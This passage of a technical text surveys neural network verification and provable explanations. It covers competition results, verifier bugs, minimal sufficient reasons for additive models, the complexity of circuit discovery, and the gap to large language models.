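| Tool | Problems solved | Properties proved | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
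| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

The winner solved 94% of the problems. Vibecheck, built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came a close second. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, searches for a counterexample and then computes bounds without splitting. It found most of the counterexamples but only about a quarter as many proofs as the winner, so the more elaborate methods matter mainly for proofs.

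One set of problems uses the hardness construction itself to encode 100 random formulas, half of them satisfiable, as ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The formulas have 2 to 100 variables. Since the inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, each network has a second output that is positive unless every input is exactly 0 or 1. One way to get such an output is to sum x − relu(2x − 1) over all inputs, because this expression is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The correct answers are known in advance, so the set can reveal bugs in the verifiers.

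Such tests are necessary because a verifier's proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT and 58 from nnenum that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, compared with one from α,β-CROWN. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while the network rounds its numbers, so their results can differ for inputs very close to the boundary between classes.

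The 94% also depends on the choice of problems. For another set, Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method meant to make them provably robust and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, 5% of the 60,000 checks ran out of time, including 14% of the checks on one network. The training also reduced their accuracy, and the two classifiers that had to withstand the larger disturbances classified only about 57% of ordinary test images correctly.

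### Explanations with a proof

The deletion procedure can find a subset-minimal sufficient reason for a network's decision by calling a verifier once per feature, which means 784 calls for a small image of 28 by 28 pixels. To keep each call manageable, many studies let the open features vary only within a small distance of their original values. The reason then guarantees the decision only for similar inputs, whereas the reasons for trees in earlier sections hold whatever values the other features take.

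*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) speeds up the calls by replacing the network with a much smaller one. The smaller network is less precise, but its range of outputs covers everything the original could produce, so a set of features that suffices for it also suffices for the original. A failed check may mean that the set is insufficient or that the small network is too coarse, so the program refines the small network step by step and tries again. Compared with ordinary deletion, this cut computing time by 41% for handwritten digits, 36% for small colour photographs and 56% for traffic signs. These savings are useful but too small to make the method work on networks thousands of times as large.

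Another approach, from *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025), is to train the network to output, along with each prediction, a set of features that explains it. Training penalises large sets and sets that fail to preserve the prediction when the other features change. Producing an explanation then takes a single run of the network. But the training only makes it likely that the features suffice, and proving that they do for a particular decision still requires a verifier.

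### Networks that add up one function per feature

Some networks are easier to explain because of their structure. A neural additive model has a separate small network for each feature, adds up their outputs and, for a yes/no decision, compares the sum with a threshold. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) find minimum sufficient reasons for these models, using the idea that works for perceptrons.

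Suppose a bank's model approves an applicant with a score 2.0 above the threshold. A verifier finds that changing each of the four features alone could lower the score by up to 3.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.4 respectively. If we fix only the first feature, the others can lower the score by 2.9, enough to reverse the decision. If we fix the first two, the others can lower it by only 1.4. Fixing two features is therefore enough to guarantee approval, while fixing any single feature is not.

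To order the features, the verifier narrows the range of possible sizes for each fall until the ranges no longer overlap, without computing the exact sizes. The program then uses binary search to find how many features it has to fix, so for 100 features it calls the verifier on the whole model only about seven times.

Bassan and colleagues compared this method with ordinary deletion on three data sets. The table gives the average number of features in a reason and the average time. They ran deletion with the features either in their listed order or ordered by how sensitive the prediction is to each.

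| Method | Breast cancer | Credit | Home-equity loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive method | 4.0 features, 36 s | 3.8 features, 133 s | 5.6 features, 318 s |
| Deletion, listed order | 16.6 features, 635 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 15.6 features, 146 s |
| Deletion, sensitivity order | 16.3 features, 637 s | 3.8 features, 408 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

The new method always gives the shortest possible reasons, and on the breast cancer data these were a quarter as long as those from deletion. It was much faster on two of the data sets, but on the home-equity loans it took more than twice as long as deletion in the listed order. Even the fastest of these runs took far longer than the milliseconds a decision tree needs.

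Additive structure makes only some queries easy. In their 2025 study of additive models, Bassan and colleagues show that a query's complexity depends on what values the features can take. If each feature has a fixed number of possible values, a program can try them all in each small network, so it can check sufficient reasons, find minimum ones and find smallest changes in polynomial time. Deciding whether a feature is irrelevant to the whole model remains coNP-complete, because the program must determine whether any combination of the other features' values brings the sum close enough to the threshold for this feature to matter.

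If features can be arbitrary numbers, even checking whether a set of features is a sufficient reason is coNP-hard for neural additive models. A single large integer can encode a hundred yes/no values in its binary digits, and a small network can extract them and evaluate a formula on them. Finding the lowest output of a network with only one input can therefore be as hard as satisfiability. The networks in the experiments evidently did not encode such formulas.

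### Finding circuits inside a network

The queries so far concern how a network's output depends on its inputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead look inside the network for a circuit, a small part that produces a certain behaviour by itself, for example when all other neurons are set to zero.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study many versions of this search on multilayer perceptrons and find that many are intractable. Several of these stay intractable even when features of the network or the circuit are small, and can't be approximated efficiently.

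For a single input, we can easily check whether a proposed circuit reproduces the network's output by running it. Choosing the neurons is harder. Deleting them one at a time, as we did with features, doesn't guarantee a minimal circuit, because removing one neuron may break the behaviour and removing a second may restore it, for instance if the two cancel each other out. Checking that a circuit works for every input is harder still, because it requires comparing two networks on all inputs.

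Adolfi and colleagues also identify more modest goals that are tractable. One is to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which works but contains at least one neuron whose removal breaks it. To find one for a single input, a program can put the neurons in any order and delete them from the end. The full network gives the right output and, we assume, the empty one doesn't, so at some point a deletion breaks the behaviour. The circuit just before that deletion is quasi-minimal. In a network with 1,000 neurons, binary search finds such a point in about ten runs. The circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, but it may still contain hundreds of unnecessary neurons, so it doesn't show which ones the behaviour needs.

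### The gap to language models

The networks in the verification competition differ greatly in size:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for sentences | about 4,000 | 30 |
| Collision warnings for aircraft | about 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of objects | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 |

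Kimi K2, Moonshot AI's 2025 language model, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. The size of VGG-16 also overstates what verifiers can handle, since some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change. Language models are transformers, whose attention layers multiply computed values with each other and are harder to bound than ReLUs. Kimi K2 has more than ten million times as many parameters as the competition's vision transformers, which have two or three layers.

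This gap remains in the problems about sentences. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier examines only the small network that classifies these lists. It can prove that the small network gives every list in a region the same class, but not that every harmless rewording of a sentence produces a list in that region, because that depends on the language model.

Size is the most visible obstacle, but not the only one. Verifying the aircraft networks originally took seconds to days per property, and the 2026 competition allowed under two minutes. But much of this progress comes from better bounds on small networks, and bounds tend to get looser with each layer.

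### What sampling gives up

Explainers based on sampling, such as Anchor, only have to run the model, so they work on networks of any size, but they can miss exceptions. Bassan and colleagues measured this on neural additive models by replacing each call to the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. Explanations for the credit data then took 5 seconds instead of 133, and those for home-equity loans took 7 seconds instead of 318. They were also shorter, averaging about three features. But a verifier confirmed only 31% of them as sufficient on the credit data and 25% on the loans. Many were short because the samples had missed a narrow dip in one of the functions, so the program had dropped a feature that belonged in the explanation.

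Sampling can still support a weaker claim. If 1,000 random completions all keep the class, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of completions change it. This is a sound basis for a probabilistic sufficient reason on any network, if the samples come from a suitable distribution. But sampling can easily miss rare exceptions. If one completion in 10,000 changes the class, 1,000 random samples miss all such completions about 90% of the time, while a deliberate search may find one quickly.
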